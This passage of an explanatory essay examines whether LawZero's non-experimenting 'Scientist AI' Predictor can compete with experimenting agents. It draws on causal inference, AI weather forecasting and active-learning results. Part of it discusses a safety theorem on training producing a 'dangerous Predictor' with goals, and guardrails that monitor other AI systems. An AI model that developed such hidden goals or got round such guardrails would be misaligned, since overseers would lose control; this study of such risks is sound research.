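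### Whether a system that never experiments could compete

Bengio and colleagues discuss the main objection in an appendix. A critic might say that competitive AI systems have to run experiments, gather information, ask targeted questions and adapt as they go, and that even using a database or a simulator often involves something like planning. On this view, a system that does none of this would lose out to agents that do.

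Research on automated science gives the objection some support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes inventing experiments as the central task of every experimental scientist. Adam, an early robot scientist, could choose among experiments of one familiar kind, on how cells grow with and without particular nutrients. An open-ended AI scientist would also have to devise new interventions and measurements when the existing ones were inadequate. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) says that biomedical progress comparable to AI's recent progress in mathematics requires a loop that includes slow and costly real tests. But in Zitnik's loop scientists choose which experiments to pursue, so the model doesn't have to make the final choice.

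Bengio and colleagues reply by separating who acts from which component has to stay honest. Scaffold code or people can search, look things up and carry out other operations, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. People can then audit the goals behind any action, because those goals are written down instead of hidden in a network's weights.

They set four conditions on tool use. A tool call must reduce the Predictor's approximation error on the current question. Its result may enter the Predictor only as information to condition on, and if the result is a document, it must be contextualised first. The calls must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, its success must be measured by improvement in the training objective, not by some effect in the world.

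Taken literally, these conditions fit computation better than experiments. Approximation error is the distance between the Predictor's answer and the posterior. In the example of the two theories, a Predictor that answers 0.5 has no approximation error. An experiment would help by changing the posterior, so a component rewarded only for reducing approximation error would gain no reward by requesting one.

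Bengio and colleagues probably intend something looser, since a newly found document can also change which answer is right. But the scaffold would then need another way to measure the value of a new observation. The information measure from 2025 is an obvious candidate, though using it would make part of the system seek out experiments. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a Scientist AI with tools or full agency to later work.

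In principle, the reply undermines claim (b), that the predictor itself must choose or run the interventions. It doesn't show that the combined system would be as capable as an agent. It also doesn't show that the system would be safe, because the safety argument covers only the Predictor.

They also caution that if the Predictor interacts with the world and learns from feedback on what its actions caused, it falls outside the setting they analyse, and the pressure to select for consequences returns. This excludes the agent Gwern expects to win, which improves by acting and learning from the results. The Predictor can still receive experimental results, such as a record that the beam missed the detector, but trainers can't reward it for having brought about a useful experiment.

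### What the records have to contain

A Predictor that runs no experiments depends on what others have recorded. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the data to be informative about causes. As the records accumulate, they must come to reveal as much about the causal structure of the world as everything observable could. Write W for the causal model, O for the observable variables and I for mutual information, which is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The requirement is then:

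I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞.

How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as observable. A statement is observable if the data-collection process has some chance of recording it, or if it can be deduced from such statements. Suppose that only one measurement could separate theories A and B. If there is some chance that somebody will make it, the records must eventually contain its result or something equally revealing, and the forecast will move from 0.5 toward 0.9 or 0.1. If there is no chance, the result isn't observable, so the data satisfy the requirement without it, and the forecast stays at 0.5 however many other records arrive.

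The requirement can therefore hold even if important experiments never happen. When meeting the requirement does take an experiment, the Predictor does not arrange one. The design in effect assumes claim (a), that the needed data can exist only if someone has intervened, and LawZero relies on someone having done so.

Bengio and colleagues also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so that past data can inform predictions about new cases. They accept that a trained Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions, and compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when new experiments probe untested conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a predictor to need experiments most under those conditions.

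### What LawZero has yet to show

The argument for accuracy relies on two limits. With more computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and with more informative data, the posterior should approach what unlimited observation would support. Bengio and colleagues don't say how fast either happens, and they assume the first instead of proving it. From that assumption they derive that the Predictor will rarely be overconfident relative to the posterior, for example by giving a probability above 95 per cent when the posterior probability is below 90 per cent. Until the Predictor is close to the posterior, they would rely on safety margins and on withholding doubtful answers.

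Experiments are needed to find out how well real networks approximate a posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests that compare existing language models' beliefs with exact Bayesian answers and check whether deviations from those answers lead the models to choose worse experiments. Running similar tests on a trained Predictor would be more informative than a theorem that assumes unlimited computing power.

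The safety argument concerns what might happen during training. A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, and the posterior at the other end has none either. The worry is about the networks in between. Bengio and colleagues sort possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has screened them, would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set threshold. Their main theorem is:

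probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and training can multiply that fraction by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in ten million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

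The proof takes only a few lines assuming C exists, so the argument depends on the sizes of C and R, which nobody can compute directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

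They stress that the number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption for neural networks because their answers all come from the same weights. One learned mistake, such as treating gradual flattery as harmless, could produce all ten thousand errors together, and the fraction might then be closer to one in a hundred. Researchers could refute a small R by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but Bengio and colleagues note that failing to find any would not show that R is small.

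The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If a hazard would show up only in an experiment that nobody has run, the posterior may underestimate it. In that case, the guardrail and the test of whether the guardrail is good enough will underestimate it too. Bengio and colleagues treat the adequacy of the data as a separate question, and they exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data.

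LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, goes further, saying there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for a fixed dataset, because training toward the posterior would improve both. But a rival system that is free to collect more data could gain the 0.53 bits in the two-theories example, while LawZero's system would have to wait for someone to supply the result.

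Outside commentators have raised broader doubts. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay written before the July 2026 paper, predicts that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions how an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design partly answers the second objection by representing the Predictor's released forecasts as variables whose effects the Predictor can estimate. *AI Safety* (September 2026) is more favourable but treats the Predictor as one layer of protection alongside independent checks and operational controls.

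The largest gap in the case concerns capability at scale. Bengio and colleagues argue that their data format keeps everything a language model needs to predict the next word, so a Predictor could in principle know as much as a language model trained on the same text. They haven't tested this. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and their full design trains the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model.

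LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page included an experiment on whether existing language models detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no results from a trained Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether other AI systems' actions would cause harm. A successful guardrail would be evidence that the Predictor can judge risks, but it wouldn't show that a system that waits for other people's experiments can keep up in scientific research.

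## What can and cannot be predicted from observation alone

LawZero would have its Predictor wait for experiments that other people run. How much accuracy the Predictor loses by waiting depends on how often a question needs an experiment. Claim (a), that the needed data exist only if somebody has intervened, is true of only some questions about the physical world.

### Two explanations that watching can't separate

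Suppose a machine has two lamps, X and Y. Each is lit half the time, and they match 80 per cent of the time. A long log therefore shows both lit in 40 per cent of entries, both dark in 40 per cent, only X lit in 10 per cent and only Y lit in 10 per cent.

The wiring might run from X to Y, so that X lights at random and Y copies it with probability 0.8, or it might run from Y to X. Both explanations predict the same four percentages, so a longer log wouldn't help to tell them apart. As long as nobody touches the machine, a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. A forecaster who sees that X is lit should assign probability 0.8 to Y being lit, and will lose 0.72 bits on average whichever way the wiring runs.

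The explanations imply different probabilities for Y when somebody forces X on. If X drives Y, the probability that Y is lit is 0.8. If Y drives X, forcing X on leaves that probability at 0.5. In the second case, a forecaster who wrongly believes that X drives Y will say 0.8, losing 0.32 bits when Y is lit and 2.32 bits when it isn't. Each happens half the time, so the average loss is 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for the correct forecast of 0.5.

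| Forecast that Y is lit after X is forced on | Average loss if X drives Y | Average loss if Y drives X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (believes X drives Y) | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 (believes Y drives X) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 (thinks both equally likely) | 0.80 | 1.07 |

A perfect Predictor of LawZero's kind would give the forecast in the last row if its prior favoured neither direction. Not knowing the direction adds less than 0.1 bits to its loss, whichever direction is correct. The added loss grows with the strength of the link. If the lamps agreed 99 per cent of the time, the wrong model's loss could be 3.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for the right model, and hedging could add up to 0.36 bits to the loss from a forecast that used the correct direction.

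An experimenter can soon find out whether X drives Y by forcing X on a few times and recording what Y does. Each trial supplies about 0.3 bits of evidence on average, so twenty trials typically favour the right explanation by about 50 to 1 or better. If forcing X leaves the probability that Y is on at 0.5, the wiring might run from Y to X, or a hidden clock might be driving both lamps. The experimenter would have to force Y as well to distinguish between these two explanations.

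### The causal hierarchy theorem

The lamps are a small case of a general result. Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) labels observational, interventional and counterfactual. Observational questions concern what we can infer from seeing that X is lit, while interventional questions concern what happens if we force it on. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether Y would have been dark at noon if X had been, given that both were in fact lit. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. For example, someone who knows the result of every possible intervention also knows what happens when nobody intervenes, since doing nothing is one of the options.

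According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, data from a lower level cannot answer some questions at the higher levels. Here, "almost all" means that a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

Even unlimited observational data can leave out a large amount of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the answers to interventional questions take a number of bits that grows with n². The number of pairs of variables grows at the same rate, reaching 4,950 pairs for 100 variables.

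This is the strongest formal support for claim (a), but the theorem shows only that some questions cannot be answered by someone who has observations and no other knowledge.

### What observers can still learn about interventions

Even without any causal assumptions about the wiring, the log limits what forcing X on could do. In half of the entries X was already lit, and Y was lit in 80 per cent of those. Assume that forcing X on has the same effect as X lighting by itself, so these entries would have come out the same. In the other half X was dark, and nobody knows what Y would have done had X been lit. The probability of Y after forcing X on therefore lies between

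0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.

Both 0.8 and 0.5 fall inside these bounds, so we can't tell from the log which of the two explanations is correct. We can rule out any wiring in which forcing X on would nearly always turn Y off, which may be all that someone deciding whether to touch the machine wants to know.

Useful comparisons sometimes arise without an experimenter. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared houses supplied by two water companies with pipes in the same streets. Two years earlier, one company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among its rival's. The comparison was informative because a household's supplier had little to do with its other risks, almost as if it had been chosen by coin toss. This natural experiment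 depended on a human action, though the company did not move its intake to study cholera. A natural experiment can also occur without human intervention. If lightning jammed the greenhouse vent open at a random hour, the log would contain one.

Someone who knows how a system works can also use observations to predict the effects of interventions. Suppose half of all days in the greenhouse are hot, and the gardener opens the vent on 80 per cent of hot days and 20 per cent of cool ones. The bench passes 30 °C on 60 per cent of hot days with the vent open and 90 per cent of hot days with it shut. On cool days, the figures are 5 and 15 per cent.

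In the raw log, the bench passes 30 °C on 49 per cent of open-vent days and only 30 per cent of shut-vent days. A forecaster who gives hot and cool days equal weight, as a coin-controlled vent would, gets

- vent held open: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325
- vent held shut: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.525

These interventional forecasts are correct without anyone having run the experiment, but only if the heat of the day is the one thing that affects both the gardener's choice and the bench. The log can't establish that. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) studies more generally when an assumed diagram of causes allows such a calculation. Its motivating example is the effect of a mother's stress on her unborn child, which nobody could ethically study by inducing stress.

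Timing can also help show the direction of causation. If Y always lights a second after X, then Y isn't driving X, though a hidden clock might be driving both. A third variable can sometimes reveal direction without any timing. For example, suppose two lamps light independently of each other and a buzzer sounds whenever at least one is lit. The lamps are unrelated over the whole log, but among the entries where the buzzer sounded, Y is always lit when X is dark. If no hidden variables are involved, only wiring from both lamps to the buzzer produces this pattern.

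### How many experiments it takes

When observation can't determine the direction of causation, a small number of experiments may be enough. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many it takes to find all the causal relations among N variables. Each experiment sets a chosen group of variables at random, with enough repetitions to learn every resulting statistical dependence. The paper assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data.

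To identify the causal relations among N variables, where N is greater than two, an experimenter who can set only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case, even when choosing each experiment based on earlier results. If the experimenter can set any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough.

| Variables | Experiments, one variable at a time | Experiments, any number at a time |
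|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. To test whether one variable drives another, an experimenter must set one and leave the other free. Setting both breaks any link between them, while setting neither can show a link but not its direction. With eight variables labelled 000 to 111 in binary, the experimenter sets the four whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, the four whose second digit is 1 in the second, and the four whose third digit is 1 in the third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so every pair has at least one experiment in which only one of the two is set. A final round of observation, with no variables set, supplies the remaining information.

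Practical limits fall between the "can" and "cannot" columns. Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 19 experiments for 64 variables when at most eight can be set at once. The two lamps need two experiments, and the log already provides one of them, which is plain observation. Forcing X on is therefore enough, provided there is no hidden clock.

These counts are for the worst case, in which every variable is linked to every other and observation reveals no causal directions. Sparser systems need fewer experiments, while real systems with hidden causes or feedback may need more. In the ideal case, though, claim (a) is a modest requirement, because ten well-chosen experiments, which anybody could have run, would give a predictor the causal structure of a thousand variables. Estimating the strength of each effect precisely could still take a lot of data.

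### Systems that nobody can touch

Astronomers have made accurate predictions without ever being able to move a planet to see what happens. Babylonian astronomers found that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years. Johannes Kepler fitted ellipses to records of planetary positions and predicted orbits almost perfectly without being able to explain them (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). The people who used these predictions wanted to know what the sky would do when left alone. Both explanations of the lamps answered that kind of question equally well.

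Weather is harder to predict than the planets, which are few and regular, because tiny differences in today's atmosphere grow into large ones within days. For decades the best forecasts came from supercomputers that solve the equations of fluid motion and heat. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on archives of past weather have competed with them. A typical model takes the current state of the whole atmosphere, predicts its state six hours later, and repeats the step for up to 15 days. Its designers give it no equations of physics. The archives include measurements that people chose to take, some from aircraft flown into hurricanes, but nobody disturbed the weather to obtain them.

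The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the world's leading physics-based weather model and, alongside it, an AI model. It put a single-forecast version of the AI model into operation in February 2025 and a version that gives probabilities in July. The second version is an ensemble, which produces many slightly different forecasts and uses the share that contain an event as the probability of that event. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI versions beat their physics-based counterparts on most measures, typically with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower several days ahead. For rain and snow, the improvement amounted to half a day to a day of extra warning.

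Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, report larger gains for Google's newest model. They tested it on airport weather stations whose records they had kept out of training. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast's probability distribution lies from the value that occurred. In the 2024 test year, the model's score for short-range temperature forecasts was up to 40 per cent better than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble. In a live test from 1 July to 11 August 2026, it also beat ECMWF's AI ensemble, by about 10 per cent for the upper atmosphere in the first week.

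Hurricane forecasting is a similar case. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the center's official forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season with the models its forecasters consult. Google DeepMind's model was the only one that predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast 12 to 72 hours ahead, though only slightly, while the main US physics-based model was among the least skilful. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, by 6 September 2026, the DeepMind model had the lowest average track error of any publicly available model for the season so far, and a lower one than the official forecasts.

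Not every comparison favours AI. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's uncorrected physics ensemble was substantially better than its uncorrected AI ensemble at every forecast range examined, though statistical correction closed most of the gap. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared single forecasts from 11 institutions for 122 starting dates in 2024. ECMWF's AI model had lower errors than its physics-based model, and several other centres' AI models roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based model. But all the AI models smoothed away detail at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. Smoothing lowers the average error because a forecast that puts a sharp feature in the wrong place is penalised both at the predicted location and at the actual one.

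These models also depend partly on experiments. Much of their training data is reanalysis, which meteorologists produce by fitting a physics-based model to past observations to estimate the state of the atmosphere everywhere, including where nobody measured it. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The equations in that physics-based model rest partly on laboratory work with fluids and gases. WeatherNext 3 also learns from raw satellite images and station readings, but it still starts each forecast from this kind of estimate of the atmosphere. The success of AI forecasting therefore shows that a predictor can work without running its own experiments, but it is weaker evidence that a predictor could have learned the weather if nobody had ever run any.

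### Weather beyond the records

A weather model trained on an archive of past weather might do well on ordinary days and fail on extremes the archive doesn't contain. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on every reading in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for its calendar month. The 2020 data included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted separately for each cell of a global grid. ECMWF's physics-based model beat all the AI models they examined at nearly every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the old record loosely limited their forecasts.

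Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that this comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single number and were trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a 70 per cent chance of reaching 34 °C and a 30 per cent chance of reaching 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The average is 35.8 °C, so the model will never predict a record, even if it has the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model produces one outcome or the other, so it will sometimes predict a record.

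Wessel and colleagues compared the probabilities that two AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics ensemble gave for record heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for one AI ensemble and 11 to 21 per cent for the other. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for whether a record would fall were 24 and 21 per cent better than the physics ensemble's. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share of missed records to 9 to 16 per cent, so much of that gap arose because its forecasts had too little spread. The corrected ensemble's probabilities still scored worse than the AI models', partly because it now predicted too many records.

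Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have the same trouble with extremes. That now looks wrong for heat, but the question is more open for cold and wind. A local record is also a weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature never recorded in London may be routine in Madrid, and the archive covers both.

### Removing the strongest storms

For a stricter test, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, took strong storms out of the training data altogether. They worked with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is relatively cheap to train, and data from 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones run from Category 1 to Category 5, and the air pressure at the centre drops as the storm strengthens. The team made five versions of the training data:

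- the full archive;
- the archive without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- an archive of that same reduced size from which they had removed other moments at random, keeping every strong storm;
- the archive without strong storms in the western Pacific only;
- the archive without strong storms in the North Atlantic only.

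They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They ran each model from 51 slightly different starts to allow for uncertainty about the starting conditions.

Models trained on data that included strong storms predicted how storms intensified fairly well, even when a random quarter of the data was removed. Models trained without strong storms from any region failed to predict this. Their predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, although the real storms went below 970. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that it would weaken. They forecast a moderate Category 3 storm for Hurricane Lee in 2023, and the output gave no sign that the forecast was unreliable. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because these models predicted storm tracks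 and everyday global weather as well as the others did.

Models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there. Those without western Pacific examples matched the full models on 3 of the 13 storms in that region and predicted intensification in all of them. They had evidently learned something from hurricanes in other oceans. Deep storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. They reach equally low pressures and were plentiful in all the models' training data, but different physical processes drive them.

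Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness. Newer models still tend to make cyclones too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the network design behind Google's previous model gave better probabilities for a storm's position than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. Much of this bias may come from the reanalysis archive, which itself understates the strongest winds. Google's researchers added a database of historical cyclones to the training data of their cyclone model. They report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that, for storms of 2023 to 2025, its predictions of intensity, as well as track and size, had a lead-time advantage of a day or more over the leading operational models.

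The models that failed needed data on strong tropical storms, whether or not anyone had caused them. More years of observation, or observation of another ocean, would provide that data, unlike in the lamp problem, where more observation would never help. However, an experimenter who can create extreme conditions on demand fills gaps in coverage faster, and experiments may be the only way to get data on conditions that never arise in nature.

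### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A physics-based weather model can predict a storm stronger than any on record because its equations apply to all storms. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would discover such equations by itself. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws, recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data.

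They then trained the network a little further, this time to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had already learned the law should pick up the new task quickly and apply the law everywhere, but this one predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly. The team next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five separate samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. Given predictions from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

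The question itself may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. Astronomers work out a planet's mass from the motion of its moons or its pull on its neighbours. But the data did contain distance, and three of the five formulas left it out.

Lack of intervention doesn't explain the result. Newton built his theory on Kepler's laws, which came from observation, and positions over time are enough to show that a planet's acceleration falls with the square of its distance from the sun. The network had this evidence but could score well without learning the law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the reasons for the result, focusing on inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn first.

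A forecaster can predict undisturbed orbits almost as well without the underlying law, but needs it once somebody interferes. Kepler's ellipses don't predict where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine halfway to Mars, whereas Newton's laws do, for any engine and any burn. With those laws, engineers could predict the path of the first artificial satellite before its launch. So a forecaster who has found the underlying law can answer some questions about interventions that appear nowhere in the data. A very low log loss on observational data doesn't show that a forecaster has found that law.

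### Where observation is enough

Observation alone is enough to predict what a system will do if nobody interferes with it in a new way and the records include similar conditions. This is true of eclipses, most weather and much ordinary forecasting. To predict what the system will do in conditions the records lack, a forecaster needs either further records from somewhere those conditions have occurred or a law that also applies to them.

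Observation can answer questions about interference only with the help of a natural experiment, sufficiently narrow bounds, or sound knowledge of what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares's half-built apparatus is a hard case because it may have none of these. A particle beam and a set of magnets seldom occur together in nature, and if the physics is new, nobody knows the law yet. Claim (a) is therefore very plausible in this case.

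Observation alone can answer many practical questions only in part. An AI weather model can forecast next week's temperatures from its archive, but someone might also ask it what would happen if governments sprayed sulphur into the upper atmosphere every year to cool the planet. The archive contains a natural experiment, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. The eruption is good evidence about the effects of a single pulse, but much weaker evidence about how several decades of continuous spraying would affect the monsoon.

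## What is gained by choosing each experiment in light of the last

An experimenter can plan all the measurements at the start or choose each one after seeing the results so far. The second approach, called adaptive design, can cut the number of measurements a hundredfold, but in some problems it doesn't reduce the number at all.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever someone turns a dial past a certain point between 0 and 1. A forecaster wants to locate that point to within one part in a thousand, and starts out thinking it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Each measurement consists of setting the dial to one position and recording whether the alarm sounds.

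The forecaster could try positions at random. The threshold lies between the highest position that left the alarm silent and the lowest one that set it off. After n measurements, the gap between these two positions has an average width of 2/(n + 2), so getting the average down to 0.001 takes about 2,000 measurements. Being 95 per cent sure of a gap that narrow takes about 4,700, because random positions sometimes leave a wide gap around the threshold.

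A fixed grid does not depend on luck. Measuring at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999 always leaves a gap of 0.001, but takes 999 measurements.

If the forecaster halves the gap with each experiment, it takes only ten experiments to narrow it to 1/1,024. The forecaster starts at 0.5. If the alarm sounds, the threshold is lower, so the next position is 0.25; if it doesn't, the next is 0.75.

This saving comes entirely from adapting. If the forecaster had to fix ten positions in advance, the best plan would be to space them evenly, leaving a gap of 1/11, about 93 times as wide. Picking out one interval in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and a measurement with two possible results can supply at most 1 bit. Halving supplies a full bit every time because both results are equally likely. The 999 grid measurements together also supply about 10 bits, which is only about a hundredth of a bit each,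 because some results can be inferred from others. If the alarm sounds at 0.4, for example, it will also sound at 0.7.

Revising the plan just once gives most of the saving. The forecaster can reach a precision of 1/1,024 with 62 measurements by taking 31 evenly spaced measurements and then 31 more inside the remaining gap.

| Plan | Rounds | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 1 | about 2,000 on average |
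| Even grid | 1 | 999 |
| Even grid, then a finer one in the gap | 2 | 62 |
| The same with a third grid | 3 | 27 |
| Halving | 10 | 10 |

A laboratory that waits a week for each round of results might well prefer 62 measurements in two weeks to ten measurements in ten.

The difference also appears in the log loss from predicting whether the alarm will sound at a new, randomly chosen position. The expected loss is 0.72 bits before any measurement, 0.12 bits after ten random measurements, 0.07 bits after ten evenly spaced ones, and 0.0007 bits after ten halvings.

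Adapting matters so much here because each measurement can only compare the threshold with one position. If a single test could reveal whether the threshold lay in any of 500 scattered intervals, ten tests fixed in advance would be enough. The forecaster could number the thousand intervals in binary and use each test to find one binary digit of the right interval's number. Eberhardt and colleagues' experimenter used the same method to sort out a thousand variables.

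### When adapting saves less

The number of measurements needed for a precision of ε grows like 1/ε with random positions or a grid, and like log₂(1/ε) with halving. Ten times the precision therefore requires ten times as many measurements on a grid, but only three or four more with halving. Researchers in active learning, the study of algorithms that choose their own data, have found the same contrast in other problems, but it depends on favourable conditions.

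Noise reduces this gain. If the alarm gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time at every dial setting, each reading gives at most 0.53 bits of information. The forecaster then needs at least about 19 readings instead of ten, though the number still grows only as log(1/ε).

An adaptive experimenter needs many more readings if they get less reliable near the threshold, as they do with many real instruments. Suppose that at a distance ε from the threshold, the chance of a correct reading is only about ε better than a coin toss. It then takes roughly 1/ε² readings to tell which side of the threshold a position is on. An adaptive experimenter can take them all close to the threshold. Only a fraction ε of randomly placed readings fall that close, so an experimenter who places them at random needs roughly 1/ε³. Adapting still helps a great deal, but doubling the precision now takes four times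 as many readings instead of one extra reading.

Extra dimensions also increase the number of readings needed. With two dials, the threshold becomes a curve across a square. If the forecaster knows only that the curve isn't too steep, mapping it to within 0.001 by halving takes ten readings in each of about a thousand strips, compared with nearly a million readings on a grid. With ten dials, even mapping the threshold to within a quarter of each dial takes 4⁹ = 262,144 strips, and halving only reduces the readings per strip from three to two.

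Halving also fails if the alarm sounds only inside a band covering one thousandth of the range. Each reading that doesn't set off the alarm rules out little more than the position tried, so finding the band takes about 500 readings on average, no matter how the forecaster uses earlier readings to choose the next.

### Learning a hidden machine

The clearest formal result about choosing one's own data concerns finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The learner's task is to predict which strings a hidden automaton will accept.

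Dana Angluin proved in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) that a learner can do this efficiently by asking two kinds of question. It can give the machine any string and see whether the machine accepts it, which is an experiment. It can also propose a complete automaton and, if the automaton is wrong, receive a string that the automaton misclassifies.

Angluin's learner tells a machine's hidden states apart by adding the same ending to two strings. If the machine then accepts one and rejects the other, the original strings must lead to different states. The learner runs such tests to fill in a table of strings and endings, then proposes an automaton that fits the results. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The number of tests grows only polynomially with n and the length of the counterexamples.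 The learner can also check its proposals against random strings. If a large sample exposes no errors, errors are probably rare on strings drawn the same way.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that, if certain ciphers are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every finite automaton using only random strings marked "accepted" or "rejected", or even predict the labels of new strings much better than guessing. Their proof uses automata that perform decryption. Anyone can produce examples for such an automaton by encrypting random messages with the public key, so an efficient learner would break the cipher.

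The random examples contain enough information, but finding a machine that fits them is computationally hard. There are about 2¹⁴²⁹ ways to wire up a machine with 100 states and two symbols. By a standard bound, about 100,000 random examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that every such machine consistent with them all is at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings from the same source. The difficulty of finding one would be an obstacle for a network trained with limited computing power, but not for a predictor that computed the exact posterior, as LawZero's ideal Predictor would.

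Kearns and Valiant assumed that problems such as breaking the RSA cipher and factoring large numbers are hard. AI systems now contribute to cryptography, which is a reason to check whether those assumptions still hold. They concern how fast the work grows as keys get longer, so a better attack on 1,024-bit keys alone wouldn't refute them. An attack whose running time grew only polynomially with key length would refute them, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published one for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, but the argument also works with other ciphers that take little memory to decrypt, including some designed to resist quantum attack.

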